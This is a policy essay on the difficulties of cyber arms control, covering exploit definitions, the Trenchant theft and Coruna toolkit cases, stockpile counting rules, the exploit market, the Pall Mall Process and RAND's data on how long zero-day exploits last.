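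Herr and Rosenzweig object that a stockpile limit needs a definition that works before an attack. The Tallinn wording partly meets this objection because it also covers design and intention, but an inspector would then need evidence of what someone meant to do. The French defence ministry's definition is even harder to use in advance because it covers digital capabilities used against an adversary in connection with an armed conflict. The same file could be a weapon during a war but not before it, so a peacetime inspection might find no weapons.

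The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by defining weapons according to their purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks may keep chlorine to treat drinking water, but an army may not put it into shells. The convention lists particularly dangerous chemicals to guide declarations and inspections, but the ban also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. That makes the criterion attractive for software, which changes quickly.

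To apply the criterion to code, an inspector would have to establish who holds a program, which networks they mean to use it on, and whether the owners of those networks have agreed, none of which is recorded in the file. Lin thinks the most important beneficial use of cyber weapons may be letting defenders test themselves, and an army unit that tests its own country's networks may well have the same tools as a unit that attacks someone else's.

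Physical evidence helps an inspector judge whether chemicals are meant for weapons. Most military programmes need large plants, hundreds or thousands of tons of agent, and munitions such as artillery shells, which a waterworks has no reason to own. The quantity of code doesn't indicate its purpose, because one copy is enough for any number of attacks. A payload written to wreck a particular machine would be strong evidence of purpose, but the inspector would have to read it, which would reveal the weapon to him. Otherwise he would need target lists, orders and records of past operations, which governments guard at least as closely as their code.

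The Stimson Center notes a similar difficulty in the treaty on biological weapons, which allows research for protective purposes. A programme to develop a biological weapon can look practically identical to a defensive one, and existing verification methods can't establish the intention behind a programme.

### What ten experts thought

In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) reviewed the literature and grouped the obstacles under five headings: the missing definition, dual use, verification, technical change together with the role of private companies, and political will. In December 2021 and January 2022, they interviewed ten experts from Germany, Switzerland and the United States about how serious these obstacles are. They sorted the transcripts using 13 categories from the literature and six more they added as they worked.

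The experts raised much the same obstacles as the literature but gave more weight to politics. They mentioned the lack of political will and the lack of definitions much more often than anything else. In their view, governments are still discovering what they can do with cyber tools and don't want to give up an advantage, particularly if a rival might cheat. More than half the experts mentioned the problem of definition, and one rejected the term "cyber weapon" altogether, saying such a thing is "just a script".

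Experts in the study's appendix disagreed about the general purpose criterion. One could see no other way to write prohibitions for cyberspace, but admitted that intent is very hard to determine. Another thought the criterion would be useless without a way to identify the people behind an attack.

The study concludes that states should regulate behaviour and outcomes instead of technology. Pleil told Computer Weekly, in *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, that neither control of a cyber weapon nor any other technological regulation of cyberspace would work. Ten interviews are limited evidence for such broad claims. Most of the experts were political scientists, and some had written the literature that the interviews were supposed to check, as the study acknowledges. The interview guide also included a leading question about which "unsolvable problems" made cyber arms control impossible.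 Because the study was not designed to rank the obstacles, the number of times experts mentioned one only roughly indicates its importance.

The recommendation is reasonable and doesn't depend much on the interviews. A ban on attacking hospitals, for example, doesn't require a definition of a cyber weapon or inspections of a government's computers before an attack. It does require a credible way to establish who carried out an attack. Reinhold and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, because investigators now regularly trace attacks that many would have considered untraceable a decade earlier. But a rule about behaviour would leave each government free to hold as many exploits as it liked.

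## Stolen and resold exploits: the Trenchant theft and the Coruna toolkit

Two recent cases show how exploits pass from one holder to another, which makes them hard to count. In one, the manager of an American contractor's exploit unit sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. In the other, three groups used the same iPhone hacking toolkit within one year.

### Eight components and a Russian buyer

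Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency until the mid-2010s, then moved into the private exploit business. He rose to general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. According to Zero Day, a cybersecurity news site, Trenchant sells to intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

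Williams admitted that over three years he stole eight "cyber-exploit components" and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His employer had meant to sell the components only to the US government and select allies. Under written contracts, the broker also agreed to pay him periodically for follow-on support. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in an announcement with the same title, dates the thefts from April 2022 to August 2025. It adds that the contracts were worth up to $4 million, that Williams received $1.3 million, and that he kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the theft.

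Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods.

The Justice Department puts the loss to Williams's employer at $35 million. Zero Day traces this figure to Williams himself, who told FBI agents he believed just two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but the court later set the amount at $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified, and that he had sold those he thought least likely to do harm. Prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices.

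On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on the broker. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists the company as Matrix LLC of St Petersburg, also known as Operation Zero. It also names the owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, along with three other people and two other companies. The State Department sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliated firm in the United Arab Emirates under a law on stolen trade secrets that the government had never used before, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The sanctions freeze the listed parties' property within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with them.

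Operation Zero has advertised that it sells only to customers from outside NATO. The Treasury said the company resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user, in a statement quoted in Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). Zero Day has reported that Williams kept selling after he learned that a different broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold earlier.

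### Three users of one toolkit

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a set of exploits for iPhones running any version of Apple's software from September 2019 to December 2023. Google's researchers came across it three times in 2025:

- In February, they captured parts of an exploit chain that a customer of a surveillance company was using against selected targets.
- In the summer, they found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected iPhone users.
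- At the end of the year, they found the whole kit on a large number of fake Chinese finance websites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited. The criminals behind these sites operated from China and wanted money.

One of the criminals' sites carried a version that still contained the developers' internal code names, from which Google learned that the kit was probably called Coruna. The criminals kept the exploits but delivered a payload that looks for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, which Google notes a surveillance vendor's payload would not normally do. This supports Herr and Rosenzweig's point that exploits combine easily with different payloads. The security firm iVerify found the same kit independently and published its own analysis on the same day.

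Coruna may have been among the things Williams sold, but the evidence is circumstantial. The dates overlap, he sold to a Russian broker, and a suspected Russian group had the kit. Google says the kit's developers documented it in native English. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) cites press reports that Trenchant had a team working on iPhone zero-days.

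But all this evidence is circumstantial. Google names neither the kit's maker nor the surveillance company. It says it is unclear how the kit spread, though it suggests there is an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. The Justice Department has not said which products Williams's eight components attacked, and Trenchant is not the only place where English speakers write exploits. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* goes further than Google by saying that Russian state actors originally used the kit. Google only suspects that the group is Russian, and it saw someone else use the kit before that group did.

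### One, five, 23 or a few hundred

A government holding Coruna would have to declare it under the 200-exploit ceiling discussed earlier. Google's analysis is detailed enough to calculate how many exploits it contains under several counting rules.

| What counts as one item | Coruna's total | Share of a ceiling of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A toolkit | 1 | 0.5% |
| A complete exploit chain | 5 | 2.5% |
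| A flaw with a number in the public catalogue | 12 | 6% |
| An exploit | 23 | 11.5% |
| A file that Google collected | a few hundred | probably over 100% |

Under a limit of 200 items, a state could hold 200 toolkits of this size, containing 4,600 exploits in total, if each toolkit counted as one item. It could hold only eight if each exploit were counted separately.

Even the figure of 23 depends on how the exploits are counted. Three of them share a code name and differ only in a version number, and two others share another name. Each group looks like one exploit adapted as Apple updated its software. Counting each group once would reduce the total to 20. Williams promised his buyer follow-on support, which could include this kind of adaptation, so a contract for one exploit might produce three.

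Any of these rules would also affect how governments store their exploits. If toolkits counted, a government would put everything into one toolkit. If only complete chains counted, it could store the parts separately and join them when needed. That might not take long, since the developers of Coruna built its pieces to fit together. Counting catalogued flaws would leave out the most valuable ones, because unreported flaws have no catalogue number. Counting files would be nearly meaningless, since the same exploit can appear in any number of them.

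Adding two states' totals can also count the same flaw twice. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that attackers had used as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a campaign the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. If different states were behind the two sets of tools, each would have declared the same two flaws.

Patches complicate the count further. Google has matched 18 of the 23 exploits to a fix, but not yet the other five. Even if the unmatched exploits still work, none of the chains works on a fully updated iPhone, because a chain fails if any step in it fails, and Apple has fixed all five of the exploits that Coruna uses to get in.

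Apple fixed the newest of Coruna's five entry points in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. All three groups were using it in 2025. Under a treaty that limited only zero-days, or only exploits that work on current software, Coruna would have counted as zero while a suspected espionage group was using it in Ukraine.

The kit kept working because many people do not update their phones. In November 2026, *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) described criminals who were buying online advertisements to lead people to exploit kits, including some from the Coruna family. Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation and found that it had targeted over 47 countries since May. The next month, The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) reported that WhatsApp would require iPhone users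 with vulnerable versions of iOS to update. The number of Coruna's exploits that still work therefore depends on whose phones an attacker targets, and an inspector can't learn that from the code.

### A theft that leaves the stock unchanged

The owner of a stolen missile can discover the loss by counting. Trenchant still had all eight components after Williams copied them, so an inspector who counted them before and after the thefts would have found the same number.

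Trenchant apparently did not notice either. According to Zero Day, the company learned from the FBI in October 2024, two and a half years after the thefts began, that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant opened an internal investigation and gave Williams direct oversight of it. He kept stealing and stood by while the company fired one of his subordinates over the leak.

Meanwhile the number of copies grew. If Operation Zero kept what it bought and resold the full set to one customer, three holders had 24 copies between them, but still only eight different exploits. Similarly, if each of the three groups that used Coruna had the whole kit, they held 15 chains and 69 exploits between them, although only five chains and 23 exploits were distinct. A treaty would probably have to count what each state holds, as New START did. That total can rise suddenly without anyone making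 a new exploit, and the original owner may not know that it has risen.

It is also unclear which country's total should include Trenchant's exploits. Trenchant is a private firm with customers in five countries. If it sold one exploit to all five governments, each would declare it, and the exploit would be counted five times. An exploit still unsold on the company's server would not be counted at all, because no government would have bought it. A treaty could require the United States to declare everything its contractors hold, but American officials would then need a complete list of those contractors' code, and Trenchant could not keep track of where its own code had gone.

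Counting by price would avoid having to define a unit, but the Williams case shows how unstable prices are. The Russian contracts averaged at most $500,000 per component. Williams's estimate for two of the tools averages $17.5 million each, 35 times as much. The gap may exist because a thief sells at a discount, while an honest seller can charge several governments for the same tool. Still, a treaty would have no obvious price to use.

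### The market behind the stock

Governments buy exploits because few of their agencies can write all the ones they need. Uren uses the United States as an example. The NSA has its own developers and wants exploits it can use quietly for a long time, so it is reluctant to lend them to an agency that might expose them in a short operation. The FBI may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies have a legitimate use for exploits but lack the people to build them.

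Some of the best evidence on the mix of bought and home-made exploits comes from Vault 7, a collection of leaked CIA documents that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017. As Smeets reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, the documents showed that the agency had fourteen exploits for Apple's iPhone software at the time and had bought four of them. One agency's supply for one product can't give a general ratio, but it shows that even a very well-funded agency bought part of its stock.

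A buyer can pay extra for an exclusive exploit, which the seller promises to sell to nobody else, or buy a cheaper non-exclusive one. If one customer uses a non-exclusive exploit carelessly and a defender notices, the software vendor writes a patch and every customer loses the exploit. How long an exploit stays useful already varies a great deal, and Smeets argues that sharing one with unknown buyers encourages each of them to use it before it stops working. Exclusive contracts reduce this danger but don't remove it, because a broker may quietly resell the exploit or the developer may offer it to several brokers. Trenchant was supposed to sell only to select allies, but its exploits still reached a Russian broker.

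*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they have a unique capability, because sellers conceal their business and researchers working separately increasingly find the same flaws. Middlemen with government connections raise prices in the United States and its Five Eyes partners and weaken trust between buyers and sellers. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential connectors in the supply chain and treats their lack of transparency as a gap in current policy.

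China relies more on its own researchers. DeSombre Bernsen writes that since 2016 it has been directing exploits from the East Asian market to its military and intelligence services and away from the United States. Chinese agencies use decentralized contracts, outsource operations to companies and keep using exploits for flaws that are already public. According to Uren, a Chinese law in force since 2021 requires researchers to report flaws to the state, and Russian lawmakers were working on a similar bill in October 2025. DeSombre Bernsen says that China's domestic supply is far larger than that of the United States, but also urges Washington to invest more in exploits, so the comparison should be treated with some care. The difference in organization matters for arms control either way, because when researchers have to report a flaw to the government, there may be no sale for an outsider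 to notice.

### Why a small declaration can be true and misleading

A state that can buy exploits when it needs them has less reason to keep many. Suppose state A writes its own exploits and holds 150, while state B holds 20 and has contracts with several brokers. Both make honest declarations, and B looks much weaker. If a state starts with *S* exploits and can buy *r* more each month, then after *t* months it has roughly

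*S* + *rt*

less whatever patches have disabled in the meantime. If B can buy 30 a month and A adds none, B catches up in a little over four months. An inspector who checked every file in both countries on the day of the declaration would have found nothing wrong.

Some sellers have offered exploits by subscription, which gives a government a claim on future exploits that a count of its current files would miss. The technology news site The Stack reports that the NSA bought a 12-month subscription to a French exploit service in 2012, although it is unclear whether the agency wanted to use the exploits or to monitor what was for sale.

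New START's rules also covered reserves, but these belonged to the two governments that had signed the treaty, whereas an exploit broker owns its catalogue and may sell the same item to both sides.

This argument has limits, because the market doesn't always have what a buyer wants. DeSombre Bernsen finds that exploiting zero-days is becoming harder and more expensive, and warns that a government that loses a capability has no guarantee of finding a similar one. A state that needs to get into one unusual system by a certain date would be unwise to rely on a broker. But several firms compete to supply governments with exploits for widely used products such as phones, so for those products a small stock is weak evidence of a small capability.

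### Watching the sellers

Exploits are hard to find, but the companies that sell them are often fairly easy to find. OFAC's notice gives the street address, website, tax number and registration date of Operation Zero, a broker that advertises publicly. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries that take part in the spyware market, but nobody could make such a list of the exploits they sell.

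DeSombre Bernsen reports that Google attributed around half of the zero-days it found in use in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors with government customers. The figure covers only detected attacks, and companies that sell to many customers may be easier to catch than a careful intelligence agency. Still, if the figure is roughly right, governments that watched sellers closely would see a large part of the supply without inspecting anyone's secret networks.

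The Williams case gives some support to this approach. Trenchant's own controls did not stop him, and the company learned from the FBI that its tools had reached a foreign broker. Investigators then had contracts, payments and a $1.5 million house to work with. Stealing files leaves the originals in place, but selling them usually involves a buyer and a payment.

However, companies can move. The two other firms on OFAC's list have addresses in Dubai, and their owners set them up in December 2024 and in 2025. A broker that says it sells only outside NATO may not lose many customers when Americans can no longer deal with it. The sanctions may do more to discourage suppliers like Williams, who lived in Washington. They don't stop a government's own staff from writing exploits, and if they make buying harder, governments may write more of their own, which outsiders see even less of.

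### The Pall Mall Process

The main international attempt to regulate the sellers is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in 2024. It covers commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware and exploits for sale. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) is voluntary and non-binding, and 27 countries have signed it.

On 11 November 2026, the participants added guidelines for companies. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed them at a conference with representatives from 43 countries. The guidelines ask companies to vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. They carry no penalties, and pressure to comply is supposed to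 come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. A broker whose main customers ignore the guidelines will therefore face little pressure to follow them.

Human rights groups wanted the guidelines to go further. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that Access Now had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable a tool after selling it. These make sense for spyware that a customer runs through the vendor's servers, but they would do much less for a bare exploit, because a buyer who has the code can remove the switch. More generally, Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told The Record that the same rules would not fit both spyware vendors and exploit brokers.

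The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's industry study, *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, found little evidence that the countries behind the 2025 code had so far changed how they handle these tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of those countries, including the United States, France and Germany. This is a harsh test, since the code doesn't ban such companies.

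None of the Pall Mall texts limits how many exploits anyone may hold, so the participants don't have to work out how to count Coruna. They still need to know whether governments and companies are doing what they promised. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that countries are taking steps at home, but there is no clear way to track those steps and no real mechanism for reporting back.

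## How long a zero-day lasts: RAND's study of a private arsenal

A stock of exploits can shrink even if nobody sells or deletes any, because an exploit loses much of its value once other people find the flaw it uses. How fast this happens affects how long a declaration would stay accurate. Some of the best public evidence comes from RAND, an American research organization, which obtained the records of a private group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 of the group's exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016.

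Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to keep it anonymous. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so they treat its stock of exploits as a rough stand-in for a state's. The exploits attack the products of 64 vendors, most often Microsoft (55 exploits) and Linux (39). The records show when BUSBY found each flaw, when it had a working exploit, and when an outsider found the same flaw, if one did.

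### Alive, dead and in between

Ablon and Bogart call an exploit alive until the flaw it uses becomes public, and dead after that. An exploit that needs several flaws dies when any one of them becomes public.

On 1 March 2016, when the records end, 66 of the 207 exploits were alive in products their vendors still maintained. Outsiders had found and published the flaws behind another 75. In six of those cases, they had only mentioned the flaw on a mailing list, in a blog or in a book, sometimes without realizing that it affected security. BUSBY itself had published eight flaws.

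The other 58 are harder to classify. Thirteen were "immortal", because the vendor had stopped maintaining the product and would never release a patch. In 21 cases, programmers had removed the flaw by accident while rewriting the code, so the exploit worked only on older versions. BUSBY was unsure about the remaining 24. If a treaty covered only living exploits, BUSBY's stock would be 66. Including the immortal ones would make it 79, and including the 21 that work on older versions would make it 100.

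### What the lifetimes measure

To estimate how long exploits live, Ablon and Bogart used 127 that were still alive or had died because an outsider discovered the flaw, and for which they knew the date BUSBY found it. Of these, 63 had died and 64 were still alive. They could not average all the lifetimes, because the living exploits' full lifetimes were not yet known, and averaging only the dead ones would have made exploits look too short-lived.

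Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. A standard solution, which Ablon and Bogart also used, is the Kaplan-Meier method. At each age at which an exploit dies, it takes the share of exploits still under observation that survive, and multiplies these shares together:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

*S*(*t*) is the estimated chance that an exploit survives to age *t*. For each age at which exploits die, *n* is the number under observation just before that age and *d* is the number that die. An exploit that BUSBY found two years before the records end contributes two years of data and then drops out of the calculation.

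By this method, a quarter of the exploits were dead within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years. The last figure is much less reliable than the others because it depends on a single death among the only three exploits observed for more than nine years.

The average of 6.9 years depends on a further assumption, because the survival curve stops before it reaches zero. Ablon and Bogart extended it with an exponential model, in which an exploit faces the same risk of death at every age. They estimated that risk at 0.145 a year, which gives an average of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.39 to 8.84 years.

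### Why 5.7 percent a year is a different kind of figure

Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stock within a year. This figure is the median of yearly shares, according to Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. At the end of each year, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the stock that had died during the year, removed those exploits, and carried the rest forward along with any new ones.

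An exploit with a constant risk of 0.145 a year has a 13 percent chance of dying within a year, more than twice the median yearly share. One reason for the gap is that the yearly stock includes the immortal exploits, the ones that work only on older versions and the unclear cases, which the lifetime analysis leaves out. They make the stock larger without adding many deaths. The other reason is that the median barely reflects years when an unusually large share of exploits died. The standard deviation of the yearly shares is 6.79 percentage points, which is more than the median. When Ablon and Bogart used 30-day periods instead, the median fell to zero, although exploits still died in some months.

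The rediscovery rate also depends heavily on the length of the period. The median was 0.87 percent with 90-day periods, but if BUSBY had never thrown anything out, about 40 percent of its stock would have been dead after 14 years. A rate quoted without its period can therefore make the risk look tiny or very large.

### The limits of one seller's records

All of these data come from one group, BUSBY, and Ablon and Bogart warn against applying the findings to stocks that differ much from its own. The data leave out 20 to 30 exploits, mostly from the later years, because they were too sensitive. Other people, including other governments, may also know about some of the "living" exploits and have kept quiet.

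The 6.9-year figure may also overstate how long an exploit works on up-to-date software, because the lifetime analysis excludes flaws that programmers removed by accident. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart in interviews that code changes broke most of their exploits and that independent rediscovery was less common.

BUSBY also bought nine exploits from outside researchers. Two stopped working on current versions when programmers rewrote the code, and the other seven lasted an average of 521 days, or 1.4 years. Seven is a small sample, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the 6.9-year figure to a government that buys many of its exploits.

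Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports a much shorter estimate from Logan Brown, the chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, a firm that sells zero-days for attack and defence. Brown said the average lifespan was closer to one year, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years. RAND, by contrast, estimated that 63 percent of exploits are still alive after three years.

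Brown may have been thinking only of exploits that had already died. Of the 63 that died in RAND's analysis, 26 did so within their first year. Exodus's own policy could also have shortened the lives of many of its zero-days, because in 2016 the firm announced that it would disclose flaws to vendors after offering them to its customers for 90 days.

Brown also pointed out that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so. This is a serious objection to applying RAND's average to today's exploits, since many of the lifetimes it includes began before 2010. But the 127 dated records are still better evidence about the past than one executive's impression.

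### How often two people find the same flaw

Other researchers have studied rediscovery using flaws reported to software vendors. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7 percent had been reported by two separate parties, with rates ranging from 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 percent for Android phones. Andy Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate of just under 8 percent.

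Herr and his co-authors corrected their first version, which gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. Google's automatic testing system had created many of the duplicate reports in Chrome's database, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Removing them lowered the rates by about three percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

These rates aren't directly comparable with RAND's 5.7 percent. Herr and colleagues start from flaws that someone has already reported, and more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A patch reduces the opportunity for another report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, notes that a slower patch gives other researchers more time to find the same flaw. BUSBY didn't normally report its flaws to vendors,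 so the flaws could stay unpatched for years. They may also have been harder to find than the flaws people report for a reward.

For arms control, the most useful number would be the overlap between two rival governments' stocks, which none of these studies measures. Ablon and Bogart compare a private stock with public knowledge because they could not get a second private stock. They think the overlap between governments could be higher than 5.7 percent, since government hackers may use similar methods on similar targets. But it could also be lower, since each government needs only a few flaws in any one product. The scheme described earlier for comparing stocks in private would be much more useful if the overlap were high.

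Leaks provide only a little evidence on how often different groups find the same vulnerability. Herr and colleagues mention five serious vulnerabilities from a leak of NSA tools, one of which other attackers had already found and used. That is 20 percent, but nobody outside the agency knows how typical those five were.

### A declared stock of 100 exploits

Suppose a government declares 100 working zero-day exploits on 1 January and adds none during the year. If they face a constant risk, the number left after *t* years is

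*N*(*t*) = 100 × *e*^(−*t*/*L*)

where *L* is the average life in years. The table compares RAND's average and Brown's with the survival rates that Ablon and Bogart estimated from BUSBY's records without assuming a constant risk.

| Years since discovery | Average life of 6.9 years | Average life of one year | BUSBY's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 37 | 79 |
| 2 | 75 | 14 | 71 |
| 3 | 65 | 5 | 63 |
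| 5 | 48 | 1 | 50 |

If zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average, a yearly declaration would still be mostly right when the next one was due. But with a one-year average, about eight of the 100 entries would be out of date after a month and 63 after a year, so the two governments would need to update their lists constantly.

Long exploit lifetimes would make the count more stable but inspections more damaging. Reading an exploit that would otherwise have lasted seven years destroys much more value than reading one with a few months left.

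Decay also weakens a ceiling on how many exploits a government can hold at once. To keep 200 working, it has to replace about 200/*L* a year, where *L* is their average life in years. That is 29 a year if they last 6.9 years on average, and 200 a year if they last one. With a one-year average, the government could hold about 400 different exploits over a year without ever having more than 200 at once. The ceiling would limit how many it could use on any one day but not over a longer period.

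The constant-risk model fits BUSBY's records fairly well after the first two years but overestimates survival before that. With an average life of 6.9 years, the model predicts that a quarter of exploits will have died after 1.98 years, compared with 1.51 in the records. Its predictions are closer for when half will have died (4.8 years, compared with 5.07) and three-quarters (9.6 years, compared with 9.53). It also predicts that 87 percent will survive the first year, slightly above the range of 71 to 85 percent in RAND's life table.

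In BUSBY's records, about 21 percent of exploits died in their first year, and about 10 percent of the survivors died in their second. A stock of new exploits may therefore shrink about twice as fast as a stock of year-old ones, so an inspector who knew only the total could not predict how many would be left a year later. Knowing what kind of exploits they were might not help much either. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in lifespan by platform or by type of flaw, source code or attack, although their groups were small.

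### Vulnerability, access and payload

A cyber capability usually needs more than a vulnerability, and its other parts can fail too. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that how quickly a capability loses its usefulness depends on the type of vulnerability, access and payload, and on who is attacking and who is defending.

Vulnerabilities, access and payloads would stop working at different rates because different events disable them. A vulnerability exists in every copy of a product and may last until the vendor finds it, after which one patch can close it for everyone who installs the update. Access exists in one network, whose owner may end it by replacing a server or changing a password without noticing the intruder. A payload that copies files may work on millions of computers for years, but one written for a particular machine can fail when the owner changes the machine's settings.

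If the attacker needs all three parts and they fail independently at constant rates, the risks add up:

1/*L* = 1/*L*ᵥ + 1/*L*ₐ + 1/*L*ₚ

*L*ᵥ, *L*ₐ and *L*ₚ are the average lives of the vulnerability, the access and the payload. If the vulnerability lasts RAND's 6.9 years on average, the access one year and the payload three years, the whole capability lasts about eight months on average. Doubling the life of the vulnerability would add only about two weeks, because the access usually fails first. A complete capability aimed at one target may therefore last much less time than RAND's figure, which covers only the vulnerability.

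Smeets concludes that this decay benefits great powers, changes states' reasons for cooperating on offensive operations, and means that cyber capabilities need a different kind of funding from conventional weapons. Great powers benefit partly because of the cost of upkeep. In *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, Smeets (2018) points out that a state that wants to attack an enemy's forces wherever they mobilize has to prepare a capability for each possible area of conflict and keep all of them working.

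A poorer state can't easily save up for this. Suppose it buys 50 exploits and then runs out of money. If exploits last one year on average, it will have 18 left after a year and probably none after five. With RAND's average, it would have 43 after one year and 24 after five. Smeets's argument is strongest for access and custom payloads, which a state has to maintain for each target. It is weaker for exploits in widely used products, since a poorer state could keep those for years or replace them on the market.

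### Do cyber weapons work only once?

An attacker can use a cyber weapon again, on the same target or on others, until every user has patched the flaw it exploits. A common claim is that using the weapon destroys it, because the victim then learns about the flaw and fixes it, but *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability* (Hall, 2017), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists several steps that have to happen first. The victim has to notice the attack, recover enough of the code to find the flaw and get someone to write a patch. The vendor then has to test and distribute the patch, and every user has to install it.

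Measurements of real attacks support Hall. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites a study which found that zero-day attacks had gone on for between 19 and 900 days before the flaw became public, with a median of 240 days. These figures don't include any time the attackers held their exploits before using them. Most of the attacks hit only a few computers, which probably helped them stay hidden, whereas an attack that switches off a power station would be much easier to notice.

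The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not believe that any of their exploits had died because a customer used them, but developers usually don't know how customers use their exploits. An exploit may remain useful even after a patch, as the Coruna kit showed.

So the claim is wrong as a general rule, but about one in five of BUSBY's exploits did die within a year of discovery, and nobody could tell in advance which ones would. Ablon and Bogart therefore advise attackers to rely on a specific zero-day only for short-term plans and to keep a few spares. If each of three interchangeable exploits has a 21 percent chance of dying within a year, and the deaths are independent, the chance of losing all three is about 1 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because researchers who hear about one flaw tend to search the same part of the program for others.

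### What AI changes about a stock

RAND's records end in 2016, before AI models could do much of this work. One explanation Ablon and Bogart offer for the low rediscovery rate is that private exploit developers and public bug hunters often use different methods and so find different flaws. Many bug hunters use fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs into software until it crashes, while some private groups take pride in reading the code by hand. AI may be narrowing this difference, because a vendor can use a model to read far more code than its employees could check.

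*Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) studied how programmers revised Firefox, Linux and a widely used software library across 87 versions. Lohn assumed that someone could find a well-hidden flaw only by examining the exact lines that contain it, and an obvious one by examining any part of the file. A flaw could then survive for years in code that nobody had a reason to revise. If a vendor has an AI model check every line before each release, flaws in old code are no longer as well protected from discovery, although the AI model may still miss them.

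Rediscovery could also rise if rival governments and vendors all search for flaws with a few similar AI models. Ablon and Bogart note that researchers who use the same techniques may find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. More rediscovery would strengthen the case for disclosing a flaw instead of keeping it, because a rival would be more likely to have it already.

But AI can also help attackers replace what they lose. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and finding the flaw generally took longer. If AI shortens both steps, a government can make more exploits in a year with the same staff. In the long run, a stock with constant losses settles at

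*N* = *r* × *L*

where *r* is the number of new exploits a year and *L* is their average life. A government that adds 29 a year with an average life of 6.9 years ends up with about 200. Suppose AI halves the average life and doubles the number of new exploits. The government still ends up with 200, but it now loses and replaces 58 a year instead of 29. If AI helped only defenders, the stock would fall to 100, and if it helped only attackers, it would grow to 400. A yearly total could therefore stay the same while both sides became much faster.

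Governments may also lose zero-days in batches. When a vendor first runs a better AI model over an entire product, it may find several old flaws at once, and every government that was keeping them secret would lose them all. Nobody could predict this from an average lifespan, and a declaration could become badly outdated within a few weeks.

*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) argues that defenders should concentrate on vulnerabilities instead of waiting for unusual behaviour, and cites recent advances in using machine learning to find them. Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them and users install the patches. Until users install a published patch, attackers can use it to work out where the flaw is. For a power plant that takes months to install updates, the zero-days in a rival's stock may matter less than the flaws that have just become public.

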